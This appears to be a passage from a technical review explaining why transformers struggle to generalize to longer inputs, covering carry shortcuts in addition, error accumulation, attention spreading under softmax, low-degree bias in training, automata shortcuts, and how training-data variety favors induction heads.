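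Both models had trouble where the rule predicts it, but they did much better than a coin toss, so they must get some information from the units. Evidence from probes supports this. While the models were writing the hundreds digit, a probe could identify the units digit with up to about 24% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

Baeumel and colleagues also compare the rule with the models' overall accuracy on two-number sums. They predict that the models will get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and the models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. But this prediction treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum, and the rule would be right only 95% of the time. The prediction comes close partly because two errors cancel out. It underestimates both how often the models have to guess and how well they guess. The evidence therefore suggests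 that the models handle distant carries unreliably rather than ignoring them.

Llama-3-8B writes three digits per token and got nearly all of these sums right. With six-digit numbers, it had the same difficulty with carries between tokens. Its accuracy on the thousands digit fell sharply for sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, in which a carry from the tens has to pass through the hundreds.

A sum can also become harder without longer numbers. If you add *k* numbers, the largest possible carry is

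⌊9*k* / 10⌋

which is 1 for two numbers and 3 for four. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens add up to 28 and the units can contribute a carry of up to 3, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. With random digits, looking one column to the right leaves the carry uncertain 10% of the time for two numbers, 30% for four and 90% for eleven.

Llama-3-8B's accuracy on whole answers fell from 99.2% when adding two numbers to 59.5% with four and 11.0% with six. Limited lookahead can't explain all of the models' difficulty with longer lists, because Gemma-7B's accuracy on the units digit, which needs no carry, also fell, from 98.0% with two numbers to 58.3% with four. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few long lists of numbers, which would explain why the models did even worse than the rule predicts with eight or more. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion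 parameters, and larger ones may look further ahead.

A network can avoid large carries by writing out running totals. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) describes a transformer that gets each total by adding the next number to the previous total, so it never adds more than two numbers at once.

### Errors that accumulate

A network can have the right procedure and still make occasional mistakes. If each step is right with probability *p*, mistakes are independent, and every step has to be right, then

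chance of a correct answer = *p*^*n*

for *n* steps. With *p* = 99%, the chance is 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. To complete a thousand steps correctly half the time, a network would need an accuracy of about 99.93% per step.

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues also consider a chain in which each step uses the result of the one before. Let *e* be the chance of a mistake at each step and *c* the chance that a wrong result becomes right again at the next step. If *s*(*n*) is the chance of having the right result after *n* steps, then

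*s*(*n*) = (1 − *e* − *c*) × *s*(*n* − 1) + *c*

and *s*(*n*) approaches *c* / (*c* + *e*) as the chain gets longer. (Their version treats *c* as an upper limit, which makes the result an upper limit too.) With *e* = 1% and no recovery, the chance eventually falls to zero. With a recovery rate of 19%, it levels off at 95%. Long chains are therefore much less of a problem for a system that can notice and correct its mistakes. Dziri and colleagues assume that recovery happens only by luck, which makes *c* very small.

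The effect of a mistake also depends on the task. In column addition, a wrong carry changes the next carry only if the digits in the next column add up to 9, so it usually affects just one digit. If you follow an object under shuffled cups and lose track of it once, you will probably give the wrong answer at the end.

### Do models match fragments of solutions?

Dziri and colleagues argued that the language models of 2023 solved problems by matching fragments of solutions seen in training rather than by following a systematic procedure, and that their errors accumulated.

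One of their tasks was to choose numbers from a list so that the total is as high as possible and no two chosen numbers are neighbors. For the list 3, 5, 4, the best choice is 3 and 4. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 142,000 such problems with up to five numbers. The model was almost perfect on lists of those lengths but much worse on longer ones, and it had similar difficulties with long multiplication.

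They then represented each worked solution as a graph that links every intermediate value to the values it came from, to check how often the full calculation behind each value had appeared in training. For both tasks, these calculations were more common in the training data when the model's final answer was right than when it was wrong.

That correlation fits fragment matching but doesn't establish it, because short calculations with small numbers may be both more common in training and easier for any method. A better test would vary how often a fragment appears in training while keeping its difficulty the same.

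Dziri and colleagues also classified the mistakes. Steps computed correctly from a wrong value were usually more common than steps computed incorrectly. They concluded that the models could carry out single steps but not combine them. But an unreliable general algorithm would produce the same pattern, because one early mistake makes every value that depends on it wrong.

Another result is harder to explain if the models learned a general algorithm. When they multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size they hadn't been trained on, 82.3% of their correct final answers came after written steps with at least one mistake. These answers evidently didn't depend on all of those steps. The models may have remembered some products or found them in another way.

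Later studies support part of this account. The arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B implement narrow rules, and the carry errors in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B seem to come from a shortcut. But the broader claim, that transformers don't develop systematic procedures, now looks too strong. Small transformers can learn to resolve long carries, and language models trained on shuffled objects learned to combine the shuffles in pairs. None of these studies repeated the comparison of fragments, so the evidence for that mechanism is still mainly the correlation from 2023.

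### Attention that spreads too thin

An attention head's weights always add up to 1. The head calculates them from a score for each item, using a function called softmax:

weight of item *i* = exp(score of *i*) / the sum of exp(score) over all items

Every item gets some weight, however low its score. As the input grows, the irrelevant items together take more and more weight from the relevant one. If the highest and lowest scores differ by *d*, then no item among *n* can have a weight above

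exp(*d*) / (exp(*d*) + *n* − 1)

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that *d* is bounded in an ordinary transformer with a fixed vocabulary. Any head that reads the whole input must therefore lose focus if the input is long enough.

How soon this happens depends on the head. Veličković and colleagues measured *d* in Gemma 2B as it read about 4,000 tokens of code, and found an average of 5.69. At that value, a head can give one item at most 95% of its weight when there are 16 items, half when there are about 300, and 7% when there are 4,096. The largest value they found was 14.78, at which a head could still give one item half its weight when there are 2.6 million.

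The average head would already have trouble with long addition. To add one column of two fifty-digit numbers, it has to pick out two digits from about 100 tokens, but it could give them at most 86% of its attention weight. With five-hundred-digit numbers, the maximum would fall to 37%.

Veličković and colleagues tested the effect on a network with a single attention head. They trained it on sets of up to 16 items to report a property of the item with the highest value, then gave it larger sets. They also tried a version that automatically sharpens its attention when the weights are too evenly spread:

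| Number of items | Ordinary attention | Sharpened attention |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

(The numbers are averages over ten training runs.)

The sharpened version is better at every size above 32, but only slightly. One likely reason is that sharpening helps only if the correct item already has one of the highest scores. A larger set contains more values close to the maximum, so the head is more likely to give the highest score to the wrong one. Sorting has the same difficulty because nearly equal values, which are rare in short lists, become common as lists get longer. The spread of attention therefore probably explains only part of the fall in accuracy.

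Sharpening attention seemed more useful when a model could adapt to it. When Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B with sharpened attention on 30 algorithmic tasks, it helped on nearly all of them.

Attention can spread too thinly when a problem has more items, but it can also concentrate in the wrong place when a problem has larger numbers. If one number in the input is much larger than the others and than those seen in training, softmax can give it almost all of the weight, even if it is irrelevant to the task (*SSA*, 2025).

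### When a general algorithm fails too

A head that looks for the highest value follows a general procedure, because the same step works for a set of any size. It fails on 1,024 items because it carries out that step imprecisely, not because it learned a bundle of heuristics for small sets.

The same is true of accumulated errors. A network that performs real column addition but gets 0.45% of columns wrong at random would correctly add about 80% of fifty-digit numbers and 10% of five-hundred-digit numbers. The two-column shortcut gets almost exactly the same results, so measuring accuracy on random sums of different lengths wouldn't distinguish the two networks.

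Specially chosen sums can distinguish the shortcut from the unreliable algorithm. The shortcut always fails on 999 + 1 and never fails on 111 + 1, while the unreliable algorithm fails equally often on both. The unreliable algorithm should also make different mistakes on different sums with the same pattern of carries, whereas the shortcut makes the same mistake every time.

A network that consistently fails on long carries may still have learned a general algorithm. It could combine the statuses of neighboring columns in pairs, as other networks do with shuffles. Three rounds would let it follow a carry through eight columns, and it would fail on longer ones because it had no layers left for another round. It should handle every pattern of carries within those eight columns, including ones missing from its training data, unlike a network that had learned a separate rule for each pattern.

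Researchers could test for spreading attention by putting irrelevant text before a short sum. The text adds tokens but no columns or carries, so neither limited reach nor accumulated addition errors would explain a drop in accuracy. Other causes, such as unfamiliar positions in the input, still could, so researchers would also need to check whether the attention heads that read the digits gave them less weight.

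We can also estimate from accuracy on short problems how often accumulated error should cause failures on long ones. If a network makes ten mistakes in a million ten-digit sums, it gets roughly one column in a million wrong. At that rate, it would get only about 0.1% of thousand-digit sums wrong. If it fails on most of them, there must be a cause other than accumulated error.

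## Which solution does training prefer when easy data allow several?

Column addition and the two-column shortcut give the same answer to every sum in which no carry passes through two neighboring columns that each add up to 9. If the training data contain only such sums, both solutions fit them perfectly, and which one the network learns depends on the training method. The standard method, gradient descent, starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them slightly to reduce the error. It reaches some solutions much more easily than others.

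### A product that looks like a sum

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues studied this choice in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), using inputs that are all either +1 or −1. They withheld some combinations of inputs from training, trained networks to fit all the others, and examined the networks' outputs on the withheld ones.

Take the product of three inputs, *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. It is −1 if an odd number of the inputs are −1, and +1 otherwise. Suppose that no training example has more than one −1 among these inputs. Then *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2 fits the training data just as well:

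| Number of −1s | *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ | *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2 | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | no |
| 3 | −1 | −5 | no |

The sum works like a small heuristic bundle, because each input contributes independently of the others. The sign of the result follows the rule "answer −1 if any input is −1", which is wrong when two inputs are −1.

Every function of such inputs can be written as a sum of products of inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient. The function's degree is the number of inputs in the largest product, so the product above has degree 3 and the sum has degree 1. To compare formulas more finely, Abbe and colleagues add up the squared coefficients at each degree and compare these totals, starting from the highest degree. For any set of training inputs, exactly one of the formulas that fit ranks lowest, and here it is *x*₁ + *x*₂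 + *x*₃ − 2.

The lowest-degree fit can also go wrong in a less artificial task. Suppose a network has to predict the majority among three voters, and the first two never both vote −1 in the training data. The true formula is

majority = ½(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃)

and the lowest-degree fit is

½(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2*x*₃ − *x*₁*x*₃ − *x*₂*x*₃)

If the first two voters vote −1 and the third votes +1, this gives +1, although two of the three voted against.

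### Why lower degrees are cheaper

Abbe and colleagues prove their most general result for a random features model, a two-layer network with fixed random weights in the first layer and trained output weights.

Each neuron in the first layer responds to a random weighted sum of all the inputs. Its activation contains products of every size, but the larger ones only faintly. If there are *d* inputs in total, the squared coefficient of a product of *k* inputs is typically around 1/*d*^*k*. The network can use such a product only by amplifying it with large output weights. Gradient descent, starting from output weights of zero, ends at the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Leaving out constant factors, a formula therefore costs

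cost = the sum, over its products, of (coefficient)² × *d*^(number of inputs in the product)

Three of the formulas that fit when there is at most one −1 compare as follows:

| Formula | Cost if *d* = 15 | Cost if *d* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ | 3,375 | 27 |
| *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃ − 1 | 241 | 13 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2 | 49 | 13 |

With fifteen inputs, twelve of them irrelevant, the sum is by far the least demanding solution. With only the three relevant inputs, the differences are small, and constant factors could determine which solution training prefers. The proof therefore assumes that the number of neurons and the total number of inputs grow without limit while the number of relevant inputs stays fixed. It also requires a suitable activation function, the function that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its activation.

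### Where the result holds and where it fails

The other two proofs cover networks that start from small weights and can compute only weighted sums of their inputs: "diagonal" linear networks with two or more layers, and fully connected ones with exactly two. For these networks, easy data allow several solutions only when an input never changes during training. If *x*₁ is always +1, its effect is the same as a constant's. Abbe and colleagues prove that the network learns the constant and almost ignores *x*₁, so it makes mistakes when *x*₁ is later −1. For deeper fully connected networks, this is a conjecture.

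The evidence for transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained encoder-only transformers, in which every position can use information from every other, on three tasks with fifteen inputs each, and repeated each experiment ten times. On average, the transformers learned a function very close to the lowest-degree fit. Ordinary networks with four hidden layers also leaned toward low degrees but kept part of the higher-degree solution. A large learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, could increase that part.

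There are also clear exceptions:

- Random features with the common ReLU activation don't favor degree 3 over degree 4. When one input was fixed at +1, the network replaced *x*₀*x*₁*x*₂ with *x*₁*x*₂, but split *x*₀*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅ evenly between the original product and *x*₃*x*₄*x*₅.
- A transformer trained on a product of four inputs, one of them fixed, almost recovered the true product when there were no irrelevant inputs. Adding a few was enough to bring back the lowest-degree fit.
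- Some transformers with causal attention, in which each position reads only itself and earlier ones, learned a mixture.

Language models such as Llama use causal attention, so the third exception matters most for them. In one experiment, a transformer had to multiply the first two of sixteen inputs, and the first was always +1 in training. Without information about position, it learned on average 0.45*x*₂ + 0.55*x*₁*x*₂. When *x*₁ is −1, this equals −0.10*x*₂, which has the right sign but a tenth of the right size. For most other choices of inputs, the transformer again learned the lowest-degree fit. With position information, the true product's share never exceeded 0.17. So the result is probably relevant to language models, but nobody has proved it for them, and they predict tokens rather than a single number.

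Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, repeated the test with a product of two inputs. A standard transformer fitted the three combinations in its training data but got the missing one wrong in all five runs. With a learnable mask that steered attention toward the two relevant inputs, the transformer got the missing combination right every time, so the preference for low-degree solutions is not an inherent limit of transformers. But someone had to know which inputs belonged together to use the mask, and that is a large part of the rule.

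*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) reports what looks like a counterexample. Gray trained small transformers on rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. Each cell's next value is the parity of its own value and those of its two neighbors, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1 and 0 otherwise. Gray removed all direct feedback on one of the eight possible three-cell patterns. A lowest-degree fit to the other seven alone would get the eighth wrong, as would every method based on similarity to the training examples.

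The transformers had to predict four steps in a row, with each prediction feeding into the next, so a wrong value for the hidden pattern caused visible errors one step later. In 8 of 80 runs, the network recovered the missing value after 50 passes through the data. When Gray trained for 220 passes on patterns that had initially failed, 47 of 60 runs succeeded. With a related rule, networks that predicted only one step recovered the hidden values in none of ten runs.

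Gray also shows that the missing value can be determined from two steps of data but not from one. The training data as a whole therefore allowed only one answer, so gradient descent wasn't choosing the higher-degree solution over a lower-degree one that fit equally well. The finding still shows that a network can find the general rule, though not reliably, when the simpler alternative leads to errors somewhere in training.

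### Short instances as long ones with fixed inputs

Multiplying by +1 doesn't change a product, so an example with few −1s is a kind of short instance. The lowest-degree result therefore gives one explanation of why networks fail on longer instances.

With fifteen inputs and at most seven −1s in each training example, the lowest-degree fit to the product gives −255 for an example with eight −1s, where the right answer is 1. Abbe and colleagues prove that for a product of *k* inputs and at most *r* −1s in training, the fit's average squared error is larger than the square of the number of ways to choose *r* things from *k* − 1, which here is 3,432², or almost 12 million. They also trained an ordinary network on the same product with different limits on the number of −1s. When the limit was lower, the network learned less of the full product and more of the low-degree terms.

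*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) extends the argument to inputs that small instances don't use. If you write five-digit numbers in a fifty-digit format, 45 columns always contain zeros. The lowest-degree fit ignores such inputs, because if a formula depends on one, you can replace that input with its constant value and get a formula that still fits the training data but ranks lower by degree. A network that learns the lowest-degree fit must therefore get some large instances wrong if the right answer on them depends on the extra inputs.

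The two-column shortcut for carries fits the same picture. Number the columns to the right of a digit 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting with the nearest. Let *g* be 1 if a column adds up to 10 or more, and let *p* be 1 if it adds up to exactly 9. Otherwise they are 0. Then

carry = *g*₁ + *p*₁*g*₂ + *p*₁*p*₂*g*₃ + …

Each additional column requires a longer product. If *p*₁*p*₂*g*₃ and all the later terms are zero throughout training, the first two terms, which are the two-column shortcut, fit the training data perfectly. The formula is only suggestive, because real networks receive digits instead of these quantities, and the networks that Quirke and Barez studied were trained on some long carries. But it shows why a shortcut that looks at few columns would have a lower degree than column addition.

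### Training from few −1s to many

Abbe and colleagues also used this preference to design a training method, Degree-Curriculum. A product of many inputs is hard to learn from random examples because no smaller group of those inputs helps predict the answer. Degree-Curriculum trains first on the examples with the fewest −1s until the error falls below a threshold, then adds examples with more −1s.

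For the product of three inputs, the lowest-degree fit changes as follows:

1. With at most one −1: *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2
2. With at most two: *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₃ + *x*₂*x*₃ − *x*₁ − *x*₂ − *x*₃ + 1
3. With any number: *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃

The first formula does not hold in general, but it already contains the right inputs. Each later stage can build on earlier products instead of finding the full product at once.

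The curriculum reduced the number of examples that an ordinary network needed to learn a product of 16 inputs. For 30 inputs, the network learned the product with the curriculum but failed without it, even with 100,000 examples. However, the last stage of the curriculum includes examples with any number of −1s, so it makes the general rule easier to learn from a full range of data but doesn't get a network to generalize from easy instances to hard ones it has never seen.

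### Doing many steps at once

Abbe and colleagues' result concerns which of several fits gradient descent reaches. A network's depth also limits which solutions it can hold in the first place. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, examined this for automata, which are devices with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them:

new state = δ(old state, next input)

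A light switch is a simple example with two states, on and off. An input of 1 flips the switch, and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged. If the switch starts in the off position, it is on whenever the number of 1s so far is odd.

Following a hundred inputs one at a time takes a hundred steps in a row, far more than most transformers have layers. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers grows more slowly than the number of inputs. This is not the usual meaning of the word, because such a solution can be right on every input of the length it is built for. "Parallel shortcut" is a clearer name. Their theorems give these depths for *T* inputs:

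| Automaton | Layers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any | log₂ *T*, rounded up, are enough | 7 layers for 100 inputs, 10 for 1,000 |
| Any "solvable" one | A fixed number is enough, whatever *T* is | A light switch, or shuffles of four objects |
| Steps left and right between two walls | 2 are enough, however far apart the walls are | A lift with buttons for up and down |
| Any non-solvable one | No fixed number is enough, on a standard assumption | Shuffles of five objects |

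The logarithmic solution combines steps in pairs, like the associative algorithm that Li, Guo and Andreas later found in language models. The fixed-depth solution relies on a theorem from algebra that every solvable automaton can be broken down into counters and memory cells, each of which a single layer can imitate. The bound in the last row depends on the unproven assumption that two classes of computing problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. It also applies only if the layers don't become extremely wide as *T* grows.

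### Parity by counting

A single layer is enough for the light switch. Attention that weights all inputs so far equally gives the fraction that are 1s. This fraction and the position together determine the number of 1s. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the fraction is 0.75 and the position is 4, so there are three 1s. The feed-forward part then looks up whether three is odd or even.

The counting step is general, but the lookup is a bundle of narrow rules, one for each possible count. For sequences of up to 100 inputs, it needs 101 entries, and none of them determines what the network should do with a count of 101. Liu and colleagues point out that a network could avoid the table if some of its neurons had periodic activation functions, since a wave with a period of 2 separates odd from even for counts of any size.

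These constructions show what a transformer can represent. To find out what it learns, Liu and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, at one or more depths, the best of 20 runs predicted more than 99% of the states correctly on new sequences of the same length. But training was unstable. With two layers, the best run on the light switch reached 99.8% accuracy, while the median was 83.0%.

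Depth mattered most for shuffles of five objects. The best eight-layer network got 51.8% of the states right, and the best sixteen-layer network got 99.9%. Seven layers are enough in theory, but that solution would use 14,520 neurons per layer, and the trained networks had 512.

### Unfamiliar counts and lengths

Liu and colleagues then trained networks on light-switch sequences of 40 inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the networks count the 1s and look up the answer, they should fail on counts that rarely occur in training. Only about one random sequence in 1.4 million contains 35 or more 1s.

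The networks did fail in this way. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the share of 1s changed but the length did not, and it was lower for sequences whose counts were far from those common in training. The networks made more errors on low counts than on high ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to expect low counts only near the start of a sequence. Randomly shifting the positions during training, which should weaken this association, greatly improved accuracy on low counts.

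This evidence supports the counting explanation fairly well, but only indirectly, because Liu and colleagues didn't change the count inside a network to see whether the answer followed. It does rule out the possibility that the network learned to flip a stored state at each step, since the total wouldn't affect such a network. A recurrent network, which is designed to update a state one input at a time, kept perfect accuracy throughout.

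Accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than 40. Random shifts exposed the networks to the later positions and helped considerably, but didn't solve the problem.

Liu and colleagues solved it by having the network write out each state and by biasing its attention toward recent positions. The lowest-degree result suggests why writing out states could help. If +1 and −1 replace 0 and 1, each new state is the old state times the next input. This is a product of only two quantities, and all four of their combinations occur in short sequences, so no lower-degree formula fits. But the network can still count instead of using the states it has written, and writing out the states without the attention bias didn't improve accuracy on longer sequences. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) also describes weak length generalization in transformers that write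 out their states.

### Is the simpler solution the general one?

The simplicity bias often attributed to neural networks could favor either one general algorithm or a collection of special rules, depending on what counts as simple. Suppose the target is the product of fifteen inputs, each 1 or −1, and every training example has at most seven −1s. The lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data is simpler than the true formula in degree (7 versus 15) but not in number of terms (16,384 versus one).

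Another measure is sensitivity, the number of inputs that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Flipping any input changes the sign of a product, so *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ always has a sensitivity of 3. The rule "answer −1 if any input is −1" has an average sensitivity of only 0.75. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers with random weights tend to have low sensitivity. For long enough input strings, practically every choice of weights gives a transformer with at least one string where no single flip changes the answer.

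This measure can disagree with the others. Reporting the first symbol of a sequence has degree 1 and takes a one-line program, but flipping that symbol always changes the answer. The proof therefore implies that transformers should be practically unable to learn this task when inputs are long enough, probably because attention spreads too thinly to isolate one symbol among so many.

A preference for low sensitivity can also lead a network away from the true rule when the inputs contain random errors. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) shows that the best predictor for such inputs is, on average, less sensitive than the true rule, and that transformers generally learn something close to that predictor.

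Measuring simplicity by program length instead favors the general algorithm, because one short program can cover every input length, while a list of rules keeps growing. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that transformers learn the shortest RASP program that fits their data (RASP is a language modeled on transformer operations). Abbe and colleagues themselves think low degree is often the wrong kind of simplicity for reasoning tasks, and that short descriptions or symmetry may suit them better. In one experiment, they penalized a transformer whenever reordering the inputs changed its output. Its error on a task with a missing combination fell from 8.14 to 0.95, although most reorderings changed the true answer too.

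A preference for low-degree solutions can also help. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) considers data in which a few hidden variables determine many visible ones. If two hidden switches control ten inputs, any answer computed from those inputs needs products of at most two of them, so a low-degree fit reflects the small number of causes behind the data.

Broadly, training may favor solutions that are simple for the particular network to compute. In the random features model, simple means having small weights, which are also central to one explanation of grokking. In a shallow transformer, it means taking few sequential steps. Design choices change which solutions are simple, and *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) finds that activation functions have a particularly strong influence. Adding up separate contributions is simple for a transformer, so it can easily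 learn a general method for deciding whether a string has more *a*'s than *b*'s. Long carries and parity require many inputs to interact, and for these tasks the simplest fit to easy data is often a set of narrow rules.

This idea still doesn't predict every case. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) compares two tasks. Transformers have to recognize strings made of the blocks *ab* and *bbaa* in one task, and *ab* and *aabb* in the other. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, they performed very differently on longer strings in the two tasks, and no earlier theory explains the difference.

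The amount of training data and the lengths of the training sequences also affect which solution a model learns. According to *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), transformers learn to track states fairly efficiently at a single fixed length, but need far more data to cover several lengths. This would be expected if they learned partly separate solutions for different lengths instead of one step they reuse.

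Longer training examples can eventually remove the choice. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers with limited numerical precision agree on every input up to a certain length, they agree on all longer inputs. So if one such transformer solves a task at every length, any other that fits all the data up to that length must solve it too. The guarantee requires every possible input up to that length, which is far more than most training sets contain.

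## How does the variety of training examples decide the outcome?

Training data can lead a network to learn a general rule instead of a shortcut, even if the shortcut works on every training example. If the examples vary in the right way, the shortcut needs a separate piece for each kind of example. Training strengthens each piece only a little, while every example strengthens the general rule. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, proved a result of this kind for a small transformer that has to copy one token.

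### Copying by content or by position

Each sequence in their task contains a trigger token twice, and most of the rest is random filler. After the second trigger, the network has to output the token that followed the first one. If @ is the trigger, the answer here is p:

k m r @ p d s b @

One method is to look back for the earlier @ and copy the token after it. Researchers call an attention head that does this an induction head. The method usually takes two layers. A head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before, and the induction head in the second layer attends to a position whose recorded token matches the current one. At the second @, it attends to p, which came just after the first @, and copies it.

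The other method uses position alone. In the training sequences, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the copied token and the second trigger. If both gaps have length ℓ, the second trigger is at position 2ℓ + 3 and the answer is at position ℓ + 2. So a network can learn, for example, that when the sequence ends at position 9, the answer is at position 5.

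This shortcut is right on every training sequence, but it fails when the two gaps differ:

k @ p m r d s b @

The sequence again ends at position 9, so the shortcut copies r from position 5. An induction head still copies p.

### A measure of variety

Kawata and colleagues measure the variety of the training data with the max-sum ratio. If *q*(ℓ) is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ, then

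max-sum ratio = the largest value of *q*(ℓ)/ℓ, divided by the sum of *q*(ℓ)/ℓ over all gaps

A low ratio means high variety. When all the gaps are equally common, *q* cancels out:

| Gaps in training | Largest 1/ℓ | Sum of 1/ℓ | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.333 | 1.218 | 0.27 |
| 8 to 13 | 0.125 | 0.587 | 0.21 |

The last two rows each have six different gaps, but the ratio is lower for the longer gaps because 1/8 and 1/13 are closer together than 1/3 and 1/8.

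The theorem establishes two thresholds for this ratio. If the ratio is below the lower threshold, the trained network copies correctly for every pair of gaps that fits within its maximum length, including unequal ones. If the ratio is above the upper threshold, the network gets some sequences wrong. Both thresholds scale inversely with the number of different triggers. The theorem fixes them only up to a constant factor, so we can't use it to determine whether 0.27 is low enough for a particular network. Kawata and colleagues prove the result first for unlimited training data and then for sufficiently large finite training sets.

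### Why variety weakens the shortcut

The network in the proof starts with all its weights at zero, so chance in the starting weights plays no part. At first, its attention gives all T tokens in a sequence the same weight, 1/T, and a longer sequence therefore changes the weights less. That is why the max-sum ratio divides by ℓ. (T is 2ℓ + 3, but using ℓ instead changes the ratio only by a constant factor.)

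Each training sequence strengthens two kinds of link. The positional link runs from position 9 to position 5, and the content link runs from @ to the token that came after the earlier @. When training uses only gap 3 and one trigger, both links have a strength of 1/9, or about 0.111.

With gaps from 3 to 8, there are six positional links, one for each length, and only a sixth of the sequences strengthen each of them. The strongest is the one for the shortest sequences, at 1/6 × 1/9 = 0.019. All the sequences strengthen the content link, which reaches the average of 1/T, or 0.076. It is now about four times as strong as any positional link. (The full calculation has further terms, which this comparison leaves out.)

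More triggers have the opposite effect, because each trigger needs its own content link, while the same positional links work for all of them. With four equally common triggers, each content link falls to 0.019 and the advantage disappears. So whether variety helps depends on which solution needs more separate links to handle it.

In this network, the shortcut is a small heuristic bundle, with one rule per sequence length. The induction head is more general, because the same link works for any gap. But it also needs a separate link for each trigger, so a trigger that never appeared in training would have none. The theorem covers only triggers that appeared in training.

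The proof also depends on the network treating every position as a separate symbol, which prevents it from learning "look at the middle of the sequence" as a single rule. That rule fits all the training data, so a network that could learn it would probably keep using it however many equal gaps it saw in training. The direct way to rule out this shortcut is to include sequences with unequal gaps, on which it fails. Kawata and colleagues left them out, so their result isolates the effect of variety. As with the preference for low-degree formulas, training ends up with the solution that is easiest for the network to build, but here the choice of data changes which solution is easiest.

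### From the proof to ordinary training

Kawata and colleagues tested the theorem by training one-layer networks on 8,192 sequences, with different ranges of gaps between 3 and 15. They then moved the first trigger to positions that made the gaps unequal. Accuracy on these sequences tended to rise as the training range extended to longer gaps, and the networks needed a wider range when there were more triggers.

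The mistakes also fit the explanation. Some networks copied the token in the middle of the sequence, as expected if they had learned the shortcut. Others copied from the position where the answer appears in the shortest training sequences, regardless of the current sequence's length. The shortest sequences produce the strongest positional link, so networks are most likely to rely on that one. Both kinds of mistake became rarer as the range widened.

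The theorem covers a very simplified form of training, with one large step of gradient descent on one set of weights and then one on another. The network also receives the previous token's identity as part of its input, so it does not have to learn the first half of the induction head mechanism. The theorem assumes gaps of at least four, so it does not cover the examples with gap 3, although they illustrate the mechanism.

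In a second experiment, Kawata and colleagues removed most of these simplifications. They trained three-layer transformers on 32,768 sequences with one trigger and gaps of up to 40, adjusting all the weights together and leaving out the information about previous tokens. More variety again led to better copying with unequal gaps and fewer positional mistakes. The transition was more gradual than in the one-layer networks, so "threshold" may be a misleading term for what happens in ordinary training. Training stopped once accuracy on familiar kinds of sequence passed 90%, so the results show which solution the networks reached early. Longer training could have changed it.

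These networks still treated each position as a separate symbol. Kawata and colleagues leave open which shortcuts would arise in transformers that encode the distance between tokens instead.

### The cheapest mix of lengths

Long sequences lower the max-sum ratio but take more compute to process. Kawata and colleagues assume that the compute grows with the square of the gap and ask which mix of lengths needs the least compute.

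Suppose there are ten triggers and the ratio must be at most 1/10. If all gaps from 1 upward are equally common, the training data must include every gap up to 12,367. If the equally common gaps start at 10 instead, they only need to go up to 26. The mix with the smallest average squared gap uses only gaps from 1 to 10, in proportion to their length, so gap 10 appears ten times as often as gap 1. Then *q*(ℓ)/ℓ is the same for every gap and the ratio is exactly 1/10. The average squared gap is 55, compared with 348 for equally common gaps from 10 to 26.

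This calculation is too rough to use as a recipe. The true threshold could be several times higher or lower than 1/10, and the mix that takes the least compute includes gaps shorter than four, which the proof excludes. The calculation also minimizes only the compute per sequence, but the number of sequences the network needs depends on the mix too. The useful result is that adding many short examples is an inefficient way to increase variety.

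### Recognizing a task or working it out

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and copying with an induction head is a simple case. A model could learn in context by recognizing a task it was trained on, or by using a procedure that also works for new tasks.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied how the number of training tasks affects what a transformer learns. Each task was a hidden linear rule with eight weights. The prompt gave up to 16 inputs with slightly noisy outputs, and the transformer had to predict each output from its input and the examples before it.

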